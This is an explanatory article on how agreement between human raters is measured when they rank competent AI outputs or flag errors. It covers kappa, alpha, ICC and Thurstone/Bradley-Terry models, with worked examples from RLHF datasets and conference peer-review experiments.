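# Human rater agreement on ranking strong AI outputs and on detecting errors

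## How rater agreement is measured

Rater agreement is the extent to which different people give the same judgments when they assess the same items independently. It matters in artificial intelligence because developers rely heavily on human judgments of outputs to evaluate their systems, and also train the systems on those judgments. Raters are also called annotators, graders or labellers.

Suppose two raters compare two competent answers to a question about treating a sprained ankle. One prefers the shorter answer and the other prefers the more detailed one. Both then check whether one of the answers gives a higher maximum dose of ibuprofen than the packet does, and they agree that it does. Without numbers, it is hard to discuss how often raters disagree about rankings but agree about errors, why this happens or what evaluators should do about it, and the usual numbers are easy to misread.

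### The judgments and their uses

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two outputs for the same request and says which is better, sometimes with a tie allowed. If the rater gives one overall verdict, without scoring accuracy, tone or length separately, it is called a holistic preference. In numerical rating, the rater scores a single output, often from 1 to 5. A yes/no flag records whether an output has some property, such as a factual error. Span marking is more exact because the rater highlights the words that are wrong. Anyone comparing two raters must first decide how much the highlighted passages must overlap to count as the same error.

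Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for making a language model follow instructions and suit people's preferences, usually uses pairwise comparisons. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) describes the procedure. Raters say which outputs they prefer, and developers use the choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts what raters would prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. Each set of $k$ outputs for one request yields $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons, so four outputs give six.

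Evaluators rank systems using the same kinds of labels used in training, either by counting how often each system's outputs win or by averaging raters' scores. In both training and ranking, the label is treated as information about the output, so the first thing to check is whether a different rater would have given the same label.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label, so it depends on what counts as an item. For *PairPref*, a benchmark of whether AI assistants know when to apply a user's remembered preference, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) had two raters mark which of four candidate replies were acceptable in each of 400 situations. The raters agreed on 87.72% of individual replies (excluding five situations where one of them was unsure), but they picked exactly the same set of replies in only 62.0% of situations.

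Measured agreement also depends on how ties are counted. Dsouza and Kovatchev had pairs of graduate students compare 720 pairs of responses from a 2022 Anthropic dataset. The two raters made the same choice on 59% of the pairs. If a "no preference" from either rater is counted as agreeing with any choice, the figure is 81%.

Percent agreement also includes agreement by luck. Two people who chose between answers by tossing coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

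$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall proportions of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when agreement is below chance.

Take an invented case in which two raters compare 100 pairs of answers, with no ties:

| | Second rater prefers A | Second rater prefers B | Total |
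|---|---|---|---|
| First rater prefers A | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| First rater prefers B | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The raters agree on 35 + 30 = 65 pairs, so $p_o$ = 0.65. By chance, both would prefer A in 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275 of cases and both would prefer B in 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225, so $p_e$ = 0.50. Kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30, which means the raters' agreement is 30% of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement.

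When labels have an order, analysts often use a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as less serious than one between 1 and 5. Researchers also often describe kappa values with words such as "moderate" or "substantial". Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, call the cut-offs for those words somewhat arbitrary. A kappa of 0.18 in their own data is "slight" on one published scale and "poor" on another.

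### What happens when few items are flagged

Kappa depends on how common each label is, which is a bigger problem for anyone comparing preferences with error flags. Suppose two raters check 1,000 answers for an error and agree on 950 of them. Each rater flags half of the answers in the first column below and 5% in the second.

| | Each rater flags 50% | Each rater flags 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag | 475 | 25 |
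| Only the first rater flags | 25 | 25 |
| Only the second rater flags | 25 | 25 |
| Neither rater flags | 475 | 925 |
| Percent agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.90 | 0.47 |

Prevalence, the share of items that really have the property, affects how far agreement can rise above chance. Analysts normally see only the share that raters flagged, which may be different. If two raters each flag 5% of answers at random, they will agree on about 90% of them (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905), which leaves little room for agreement above chance.

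In a study by Lu and colleagues, two raters agreed 99.25% of the time on whether a preference applied in a situation, with a kappa of 0.985. They agreed 97.75% of the time on whether the request in each situation was natural and answerable, but there kappa was −0.010. One rater rejected three of the 400 situations and the other rejected six, and no situation was rejected by both. With so few rejections, chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement, slightly more than the raters reached.

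Some statisticians treat low kappa at high agreement as a paradox that calls for a better formula. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares kappa with several alternatives on invented tables. In one table, both raters say yes to 90 items out of 100 and split on the other ten. Kappa is −0.05, while AC1, one of the alternatives, is 0.89, close to the raw agreement of 90%. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer measures that behave like AC1. Such measures seem to me too reassuring for error-checking, because if "no" means "this answer contains an error", the two raters in that table flagged ten answers between them and never the same one.

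A simpler remedy is to report agreement separately for each label. Positive agreement is $2a/(2a+b+c)$, where both raters flag $a$ items, only the first flags $b$, and only the second flags $c$. In the 5% column, positive agreement is 50/100, or 50%, and agreement on unflagged answers is 97%. Kowalska and colleagues reported agreement this way for two examiners who graded the left eyes of 60 dogs, where the grade determined whether an eye counted as fit or unfit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 88% of the eyes, but kappa was 0.18. Agreement was 94% on "fit" and 22% on "unfit". When the researchers rearranged the data so that the two verdicts were about equally common, keeping overall agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77.

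A kappa from a preference study can't be compared directly with one from an error study, because the same kappa can correspond to different levels of raw agreement. A kappa of 0.40 corresponds to 70% agreement when choices are evenly split, but to about 94% when each rater flags 5% of items.

### Alpha, intraclass correlation and plain correlation

Cohen's kappa takes two raters who label every item. Large annotation projects rarely look like that, and many of them use Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of raters, with gaps in the data, and with categories or numbers. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

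$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. For numerical scores, disagreement can be the squared difference between two ratings. $D_o$ is then the average over pairs of ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average over all pairs of ratings in the dataset, regardless of item. Alpha is 1 when raters always match and 0 when ratings of the same item differ as much, on average, as ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset.

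The intraclass correlation, or ICC, applies to numerical scores. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, distinguish two versions for cases where some raters score systematically higher than others:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

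The absolute-agreement version counts rater bias (one rater's habit of scoring high) as unwanted variance. The consistency version leaves it out.

Agreement statistics can give very different values for the same scores. For example, one rater scores three answers 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. The Pearson correlation and the consistency ICC are both 1, because the second rater's scores are always exactly two points higher. Alpha is 0, because the squared difference between the raters is 4 for every answer, which is also the average over all fifteen pairings of the six scores. The absolute-agreement ICC is one third, because the variance is 1 between answers and 2 between raters, with no noise.

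The purpose of the ratings determines whether the perfect score or the zero is relevant. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* distinguishes between ranking items and applying a threshold. A generous rater is tolerable for ranking if everyone rates every item, but not for deciding which items clear a fixed bar. If "acceptable" means a score of at least 4, the first rater above passes no answers and the second passes two.

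The multilingual benchmark in Sadab and Sakhawat's *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) had this problem. Eight language models summarised the emotion of sentences in emojis, and three fluent speakers of Bangla (the only language with human ratings) scored all eight models on 290 sentences from 1 to 5. The correlations between pairs of raters were 0.17, 0.18 and 0.17, which the authors at first described as low but positive agreement. But correlation ignores differences in the raters' average scores, which were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Recomputed as Krippendorff's alpha, agreement was practically nil at 0.014, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The absolute-agreement ICC was 0.116.

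The ranking of the models was therefore unreliable. In a conventional test over sentences, 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of models appeared statistically significant. When the authors treated the raters as a sample of the people they might have recruited, none of the 28 was significant, and leaving out a single rater changed the winner in two cases out of three. They estimate that this design would need 27 raters to reach a conventional standard of reliability, and that with three raters no number of extra sentences would be enough. They acknowledge that the figure of 27 is uncertain because it is based on only three raters. The claim about extra sentences is better supported, because extra sentences average out noise in individual scores but don't remove differences between raters about which model is better.

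The ICC also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality, so it can be low when all of them are competent. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, distinguish reliability, the ability of a measurement to tell items apart, from agreement, the degree to which scores are identical. Suppose that raters have no systematic bias and that the noise in their scores has a variance of 0.5. If the answers range from terrible to excellent, with a variance of 1.5, the ICC is 1.5/2.0 = 0.75. If the bad answers are removed and the variance between the rest is only 0.1, the ICC drops to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, even though the raters are just as careful. Their scores may even match more often, since every answer now gets a 4 or a 5, but the scores are a much weaker guide to which answer is better.

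### Agreement, accuracy and validity

All of these statistics compare raters with one another. They do not measure accuracy, which requires comparing raters' verdicts with a reference, such as the dose printed on the packet. Raters can therefore agree and still be wrong. If an answer cites a court case that does not exist and neither rater looks it up, they will agree that the answer has no errors.

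Raters who often disagree can also produce an accurate majority vote. Suppose each rater answers a yes/no question correctly 70% of the time, with independent mistakes and both answers equally common. Two such raters agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of items, for a kappa of 0.16. Yet a majority vote of five of them is right about 84% of the time, and a vote of 25 about 98%. These gains depend on the mistakes being independent. If the raters believe the same confident falsehood, adding more of them makes the wrong verdict look better supported.

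Researchers use agreement as the main sign of quality for holistic preferences between two good answers, because there is often nothing to check those preferences against. A stated error can usually be checked, at least in principle.

Validity is whether a label tracks what it is meant to measure. (Shankar and Bangdiwala note that the word can also refer to agreement with a gold standard, which is accuracy in the sense above.) In the emoji benchmark, the raters were meant to judge how well the emojis captured a sentence's emotion. Sadab and Sakhawat found that the average number of emojis a model produced accounted for 78.7% of the variance between the models' average scores. When they looked only at the 2,599 cases in which two models had produced the same number of emojis for the same sentence, the model in sixth place moved to first. More emojis might convey an emotion better, so the link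 with length does not prove the scores wrong, but it makes them a doubtful measure of how well a model reads emotion. One rater strongly favored longer outputs, while another did not favor them at all. If all three raters had shared this preference, they would have agreed more, but their scores would not have been more valid.

The format of the question can also change what a label measures. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people judge the same responses twice, once by scoring each response alone and once by choosing between two responses. Raters agreed with each other about equally in both formats, but the preference implied by a person's separate scores matched that person's direct choice only 60% of the time (kappa 0.50). Some of that mismatch is surely inconsistency between sessions, but Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that the two formats also capture different aspects of quality. If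 so, two evaluations could report equal agreement and still favour different responses.

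## Why agreement falls when two outputs are close in quality

When two outputs are almost equally good, small differences in how raters read them decide which one each rater prefers. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a mathematical model of such choices in 1927. It predicts how fast agreement falls as two outputs get closer in quality.

### The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models

Thurstone's model gives each output a latent quality, a single number that nobody observes directly. A rater's impression of the output is that number plus some random noise, and the rater prefers whichever output makes the better impression. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance $p$ of preferring the better output is

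$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{q_A - q_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the qualities of the better and the worse output, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the quality gap into a probability. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because both impressions are noisy.

Suppose two answers about a sprained ankle have qualities of 7 and 6, and $\sigma$ is 1. A rater will prefer the better answer 76% of the time. If the weaker answer had a quality of 6.8 instead, that rate would fall to 56%, even with raters reading just as carefully.

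The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a similar model in 1952, with a curve that is easier to calculate:

$$p = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}$$

The $\theta$ values are again latent qualities. Evaluators often fit this model to pairwise comparisons to get a ranking. In both models, $p$ is 0.5 when the gap in quality is zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows. Because $p$ depends only on the gap, two excellent outputs are no harder to compare than two poor ones with the same gap. Strong outputs are hard to rank because they tend to be close in quality.

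The noise includes everything that makes one judgment differ from another, from lapses of attention to differences in taste. If each rater judges each pair only once, researchers can't tell these causes apart.

### From individual choices to agreement

Two raters who judge a pair independently will agree if both choose the better output or both choose the worse one:

$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

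| Quality gap, in units of $\sigma$ | Chance $p$ of choosing the better output | Agreement between two raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.36 | 0.60 | 52% | 0.04 |
| 0.74 | 0.70 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 1.19 | 0.80 | 68% | 0.36 |
| 1.81 | 0.90 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 3.29 | 0.99 | 98% | 0.96 |

(The kappa column assumes that the better output is equally likely to appear first or second.)

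When two outputs are close in quality, agreement is a poor measure of how well raters can tell them apart, because of the square in the formula. Raters who choose the better output 60% of the time have some information about quality, but they agree only two percentage points more often than they would if they chose at random. Raising their accuracy from 80% to 90% increases agreement by 14 points.

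Solving the formula for $p$ gives $p = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{2 \times \text{agreement} - 1}\right)$. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts agreed about 71% of the time. If all the pairs were equally hard, that rate would mean each expert chose the better report about 82% of the time.

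Real pairs vary in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard pairs could also produce 71% agreement. Suppose the better report is obvious to everyone in 42% of pairs and the experts choose at random in the other 58%. Agreement is again 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 71%, but the average $p$ is only 0.71. Any other mixture that gives 71% agreement has an average $p$ between 0.71 and 0.82, as long as raters never lean towards the worse report. More raters per pair would help to distinguish this mixture from equally hard pairs. Ten raters would all agree on about 14% of pairs if every pair were equally hard, and on about 42% in this mixture.

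How well an automated judge could match the experts depends on which case holds. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. This bound is right in the coin-tossing case, because no model can predict a coin toss. But if the pairs are equally hard, a model that always chose the better report would match a single expert 82% of the time and the majority of three experts about 92% of the time.

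Kappa in the same data was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. The paper's explanation is that some topics are more verifiable and others more subjective. That may be right, but the law reports may also have differed more from each other in quality. Agreement depends on the quality gap between outputs divided by the noise in raters' judgments, so we can't tell from an agreement figure alone which of the two differed between topics.

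Ties complicate the formula because they add a third possible answer. Suppose that, for a close pair, 35% of raters prefer A, 25% prefer B and 40% call it a tie. Two raters give the same answer 34.5% of the time (0.35² + 0.25² + 0.40²). If the same raters had to choose, and those who saw a tie split evenly, two raters would agree 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). Agreement differs even though the raters' opinions are the same, so a figure that includes ties should not go into the two-choice formula.

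In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers compared legal documents that a model had written to different standards, with no ties allowed. They chose the higher-standard document 66.9% of the time. Two lawyers choosing independently at that rate would agree 55.7% of the time, and the observed figure was 55.3%. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because both figures come from the same choices. It mostly shows that the lawyers' preference for the higher-standard document varied little between tasks. The lawyers also generally compared different pairs of documents written to the same standards, so the 55.3% measures agreement about standards, and agreement on identical pairs could have been higher.

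The formula gives the same result whether raters choose the better output 82% of the time or the worse one 82% of the time, so it can't distinguish accurate raters from consistently wrong ones.

### Agreement when the gap is wide

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested how much agreement depends on which systems are compared. Five experts ranked reports from six deep-research systems, which search the literature and write long answers with citations. The experts saw three reports at a time and could declare ties. Two experts judged each set, and the researchers split the rankings into 600 pairs. They then recalculated agreement for subsets of the systems, using the experts' overall ranking to decide which systems were far apart. They did the same for a language model used as an automated judge.

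| Systems included | Agreement between experts | Agreement between automated judge and experts |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Ranked 1st, 3rd and 6th | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| Ranked 1st and 6th | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| Ranked 1st, 2nd and 3rd | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Ranked 1st and 2nd | 55.3% | 43.4% |

Agreement rose when the systems were far apart in quality, as the models predict. But it did not fall when the researchers kept only the best systems, as a simple reading of the models would suggest it should. This may be because most pairs among the six were already close. When the gap is small, narrowing it further hardly changes agreement, so removing the weaker systems may have had little effect. The automated judge did worse on the best systems than on all six.

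I trust the direction of the effect more than its size, because the samples are small. If the researchers sampled the systems evenly, each row with two systems rests on about 40 pairs, and the 73.1% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The selection also favours the result somewhat, because the researchers used the same experts' rankings to identify the most distinct systems.

How ties are counted also makes a large difference to measured agreement. Hwang and colleagues counted a pair as a disagreement when only one expert declared a tie, and they report that giving half credit for these pairs raises agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. Half credit can't produce that figure, because even giving it for every disagreement would only raise agreement to 77.5%. Full credit could produce 82.9%, in which case the experts made opposite choices on only about 17% of pairs, and most of their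 disagreements would then have been about whether there was a difference worth reporting.

Agreement can be much higher when the gaps are wide and the task is simple. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, asked eight people to judge how well captions matched images. In one task, raters chose between two different images with their captions. Earlier raters had scored the two options an average of 2.57 points apart on a five-point scale, and two raters agreed 95% of the time. In another task, raters chose between two captions for the same image. The average gap was 1.16 points, and two raters agreed 90% of the time.

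The difference between 95% and 90% agreement is weak evidence about the effect of the gap in quality, because each task had only ten pairs and 80 votes. In the first task, two votes went against the majority, both from the same person. In the second, four did, including one on the pair with the widest gap in that task, 2.25 points. The high level of agreement in both tasks is more informative. People comparing captions still agreed 90% of the time at a gap of about one point, probably because it is fairly easy to see whether a short caption fits a picture. A one-point gap between two long reports might be much harder to see.

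### Restriction of range in peer review

The same problem, called restriction of range, appears when raters score outputs one at a time. This is why removing the bad answers from the previous section's invented example reduced the intraclass correlation from 0.75 to 0.17, even though rater noise stayed the same.

Academic peer review is a useful parallel because reviewers must choose between many competent pieces of work, and some conferences have measured how consistently they do it. In 2014, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, who ran that experiment, later analysed about 6,000 reviewer scores from the conference. They split each score into three parts:

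$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

The term $f_i$ is the quality of paper $i$ that all reviewers recognise, $b_j$ is how generous reviewer $j$ is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s particular opinion of paper $i$. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

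These figures show how much restriction of range could lower agreement. If quality and opinion both follow bell curves, two reviewers' scores would put two randomly chosen papers in the same order about 67% of the time. If the reviewers saw only the best quarter of papers, as measured by shared quality, the variance in quality would fall from 1.28 to about 0.31, and the reliability of a single score would fall from 0.50 to 0.31/(0.31 + 1.27), or about 0.20. Their scores would then put two papers in the same order about 56% of the time.

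The committees were less consistent than this model implies. Each paper had at least three reviewers per committee, and the average of three independent scores should correlate at about 0.75 with the average of three others. The actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the expected correlation between two single reviewers. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced one another, in which case their scores were not independent and averaging them removed less noise.

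The two committees finished reviewing 166 papers. Both accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they split on 43, which is 74% agreement and a kappa of 0.33. Calculated separately for each verdict, agreement was 51% on acceptance and 82% on rejection. Another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment at the 2021 conference with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, compared with 35.1% expected by chance. The researchers also looked at what would have happened with a higher or lower bar. The best papers are presented as talks, called orals and spotlights, and the other accepted papers as posters.

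| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | Reduction in disagreement compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All accepted papers except borderline posters | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Actual decisions plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

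The third column would fall as the acceptance rate rose even if committees chose at random, so the last column, which is in effect kappa, is the better comparison. Lowering the acceptance threshold did not change the last column, but raising it made decisions more arbitrary. One committee chose 29 papers as orals or spotlights and the other chose 25, with only three in common, compared with about one expected by chance. Closeness in quality may not fully explain this, because committees also considered whether a paper would interest a broad audience, which Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest may be a more subjective question.

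Much of the disagreement seems to involve borderline papers. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) cites an analysis that found a "messy middle" of papers on which reviewers' agreement was close to random. This group made up about 45% of papers at the 2015 conference and 30% at the 2016 one. In the 2021 experiment, the people overseeing each paper's reviews noted whether their recommendation could have gone the other way. Counting splits over such papers as consistent lowers disagreement from 23.0% to 16.0%. That still leaves many papers on which the two committees disagreed, though neither had marked its decision as close in the relevant direction.

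Knowing the work better doesn't seem to remove the disagreement. In a survey at the same conference, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed around a third of the time about which was better.

Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewing in 2014 was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers". They compared reviewers' scores with each paper's citations about seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 among 414 accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. Restriction of range could account for some of this contrast, because the accepted papers had already passed a quality bar. Cortes and Lawrence also acknowledge that citations are an imperfect measure of quality. Their data are therefore better evidence that scores are of little use for ranking accepted papers than that reviewers are especially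 bad at recognizing excellent ones.

Peer reviewers also disagree on judgments that don't involve close comparisons. In 2021, reviewers could flag papers for possible ethical problems. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Agreement on whether to flag a paper was about 96% because flags were rare, while kappa was about 0.11. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers they should flag. Asking raters for a flag instead of a ranking doesn't produce agreement if they don't know what counts as a problem.

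## How often raters agree on which AI response is better

When two people compare the same pair of AI responses, their rate of agreement on the better one is usually between 60% and 77%. Choosing at random would give about 50%. This range has changed little since 2020, although the material has gone from short summaries to professional documents that take over an hour to compare. Studies differ in who the raters are, how close the responses are in quality and how ties are counted, so a difference of a few percentage points between two studies rarely means much.

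### Summaries and early assistants

The earliest figures look very low, but they come from raters picking the best of several responses, not the better of two. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a researcher and a paid rater chose the same summary of a Reddit post 38% of the time. With four summaries to choose from, for example, random picks would match only 25% of the time.

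The raters in that project had also judged something different from what the researchers meant by quality, so for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their raters closely. New raters practised on shared pairs and saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They could ask questions in a chat room, and the researchers dismissed the weakest performers. On summaries from one small model, raters then matched researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers matched each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). Across the whole training set, two raters agreed 72% of the time. The researchers left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, so chance agreement is 50%. Because the researchers trained and kept raters partly for agreeing with them, these figures measure how well people can learn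 a particular standard. People left to their own judgment may agree less often.

Researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, which were between a model's summary and one written by the post's author. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest, which were between two summaries from the same model.

Where there were enough judgments, Stiennon and colleagues replaced the single rater with the majority of three, and agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. This increase helps show whether raters make occasional mistakes on every pair or guess on some pairs and get the rest right. If 44% of pairs were obvious and everyone guessed at random on the rest, a majority would match the researchers no more often than a single rater does. If every pair were equally hard, and raters and researchers were equally accurate, agreement would rise to about 78%. The pairs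 of summaries therefore seem much closer to equally hard, in which case extra raters are worth paying for.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant for general requests rather than just summaries. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each request. OpenAI had selected them partly for how often their rankings agreed with its researchers', with a soft cut-off at 75%. These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group that OpenAI had not screened agreed 77.3% of the time. Evidently, raters can agree this often without screening, though the second group may have judged easier pairs. Raters could declare ties, so chance agreement is only approximately 50%.

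Preferences were also similar across groups of raters. OpenAI split its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of raters in those four groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of raters in the fifth group 69.6% of the time.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic selected crowdworkers mainly by how well they wrote, let them decide what "helpful" meant, and did not filter them for agreement. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, even though the dataset leaves out ties and the weakest preferences.

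The lower figure may reflect the material as well as the untrained raters. Open-ended conversations leave more room for disagreement than short summaries. The researchers also suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. They did not expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking. Crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken links, so anyone who clicked on the links would have had a reason to choose differently.

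### Agreement and the strength of a preference

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of Llama models, has indirect evidence about which pairs raters disagree on. Raters marked whether the response they preferred was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta checked how often its reward models gave the higher score to the response the rater preferred. The models were most accurate on "significantly better" pairs, and their accuracy declined gradually as the responses became more similar.

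A reward model's accuracy differs from agreement between two people, so the decline could mean either that raters chose nearly at random on close pairs or that the model failed to detect a real difference. Stiennon and colleagues' work suggests that raters have some idea when they are guessing. The researchers asked raters to mark their confidence on a nine-point scale, then worked out the level above which they expected each rater's choices to match the researchers' own 80% of the time.

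Meta emphasised that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving its chat model. That makes sense for training, where a model gains more from avoiding a much worse answer than a slightly worse one. But when someone ranks several competent systems, most of the pairs are close, so accuracy on similar responses matters more.

Anthropic's researchers measured the effect of closeness more directly. Their reward model scores each response, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that a crowdworker will prefer the higher-scoring response. When they trained the reward model only on helpfulness comparisons, crowdworkers' choices in held-out data matched these predictions very closely. With a one-point gap, the predicted probability is about 73%. If every crowdworker has that same probability of preferring the higher-scoring response,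 two of them would agree about 61% of the time. With a two-point gap, they would agree about 79% of the time.

The model's accuracy fell when the researchers kept only pairs in which both responses scored highly. One possible explanation is that two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. The model's training data also contained few such responses, and telling sophisticated responses apart may take more skill. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much harder strong outputs are for people to compare.

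### Agreement after removing the disputes

Some datasets have very high agreement because their makers calculated it after discarding the pairs that raters disagreed about. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) reports agreement at each stage of filtering, so the effect is easy to see.

The data vendor Scale AI had three to five raters compare each pair of responses. They scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero for ties because Wang and colleagues wanted raters to look closely at small differences, but raters could reject both responses as too bad to compare. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.489.

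Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the pair if those ratings were more than two points apart. For example, ratings of −3, −1, 2 and 3 become −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they would drop that pair. This step removed 10% of pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. They also removed pairs whose average rating rounded to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1, which raised kappa to 0.878. Together, the two steps removed about 30% of the pairs.

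Wang and colleagues describe the first increase as a sign that removing outliers is effective, but keeping the most similar ratings would raise agreement even if the ratings were random. If five people tossed coins to choose between two responses, at least three would make the same choice, so the three most similar choices would always agree perfectly. The 0.878 measures how consistent the remaining labels are with each other, and only the 0.489 is very informative about how often people agree.

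It is less clear whether removing disputed pairs helps a reward model. Wang and colleagues removed them to avoid training on noise. But when Stiennon and colleagues left out low-confidence labels, their reward model generally became less accurate. Most of those pairs had only one rater, so this result doesn't settle whether to keep pairs on which several raters disagree.

Forcing a choice seems to reveal differences that don't show up in scores. Raters also scored each response separately for helpfulness, and in 45.5% of pairs with equal scores, they still had an overall preference for one response. Some of these preferences may have had little to do with quality. Raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, possibly because of reading order, although stronger models may also have written more of the second responses.

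### One overall preference or a narrower question

Raters sometimes agree more when they judge one quality at a time. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time on a single overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

By contrast, *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, found more agreement on safety than on helpfulness. Its student raters agreed 86% of the time on which response was more harmless and 70% of the time on which was more helpful. Whether safety or helpfulness is harder to agree on probably depends on the responses. Raters can easily tell which response is safer if one refuses a dangerous request and the other complies, but this is much harder if both comply with a warning.

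Agreement also varies with the kind of task. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, four native English speakers with university degrees judged each pair of responses. Agreement between each rater and the others averaged 67.0%, but ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven categories of task. A study could therefore change its overall agreement rate by several points just by changing the mix of tasks.

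In *SHARD* (2026), a paper on making models safe without making them unhelpful, three crowdworkers compared 50 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. Their kappa for helpfulness was 0.48. The paper also reports that all three gave different answers for only one pair, but this is weak evidence of agreement because complete disagreement requires one rater to choose each response and the third to call a tie. If raters called ties 10% of the time and otherwise chose between the responses at random, that would happen in only about 12% of pairs.

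*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) has the most useful comparison for coarse evaluation, because the same raters judged both whether each output was acceptable and which of two outputs was better. Two raters looked at each of 119 pairs of outputs from ChatGPT and two versions of Tülu, an open model. They agreed 84% of the time on whether an output was acceptable. Their agreement score for which output was better was 72%, with half a point when only one of them called a tie.

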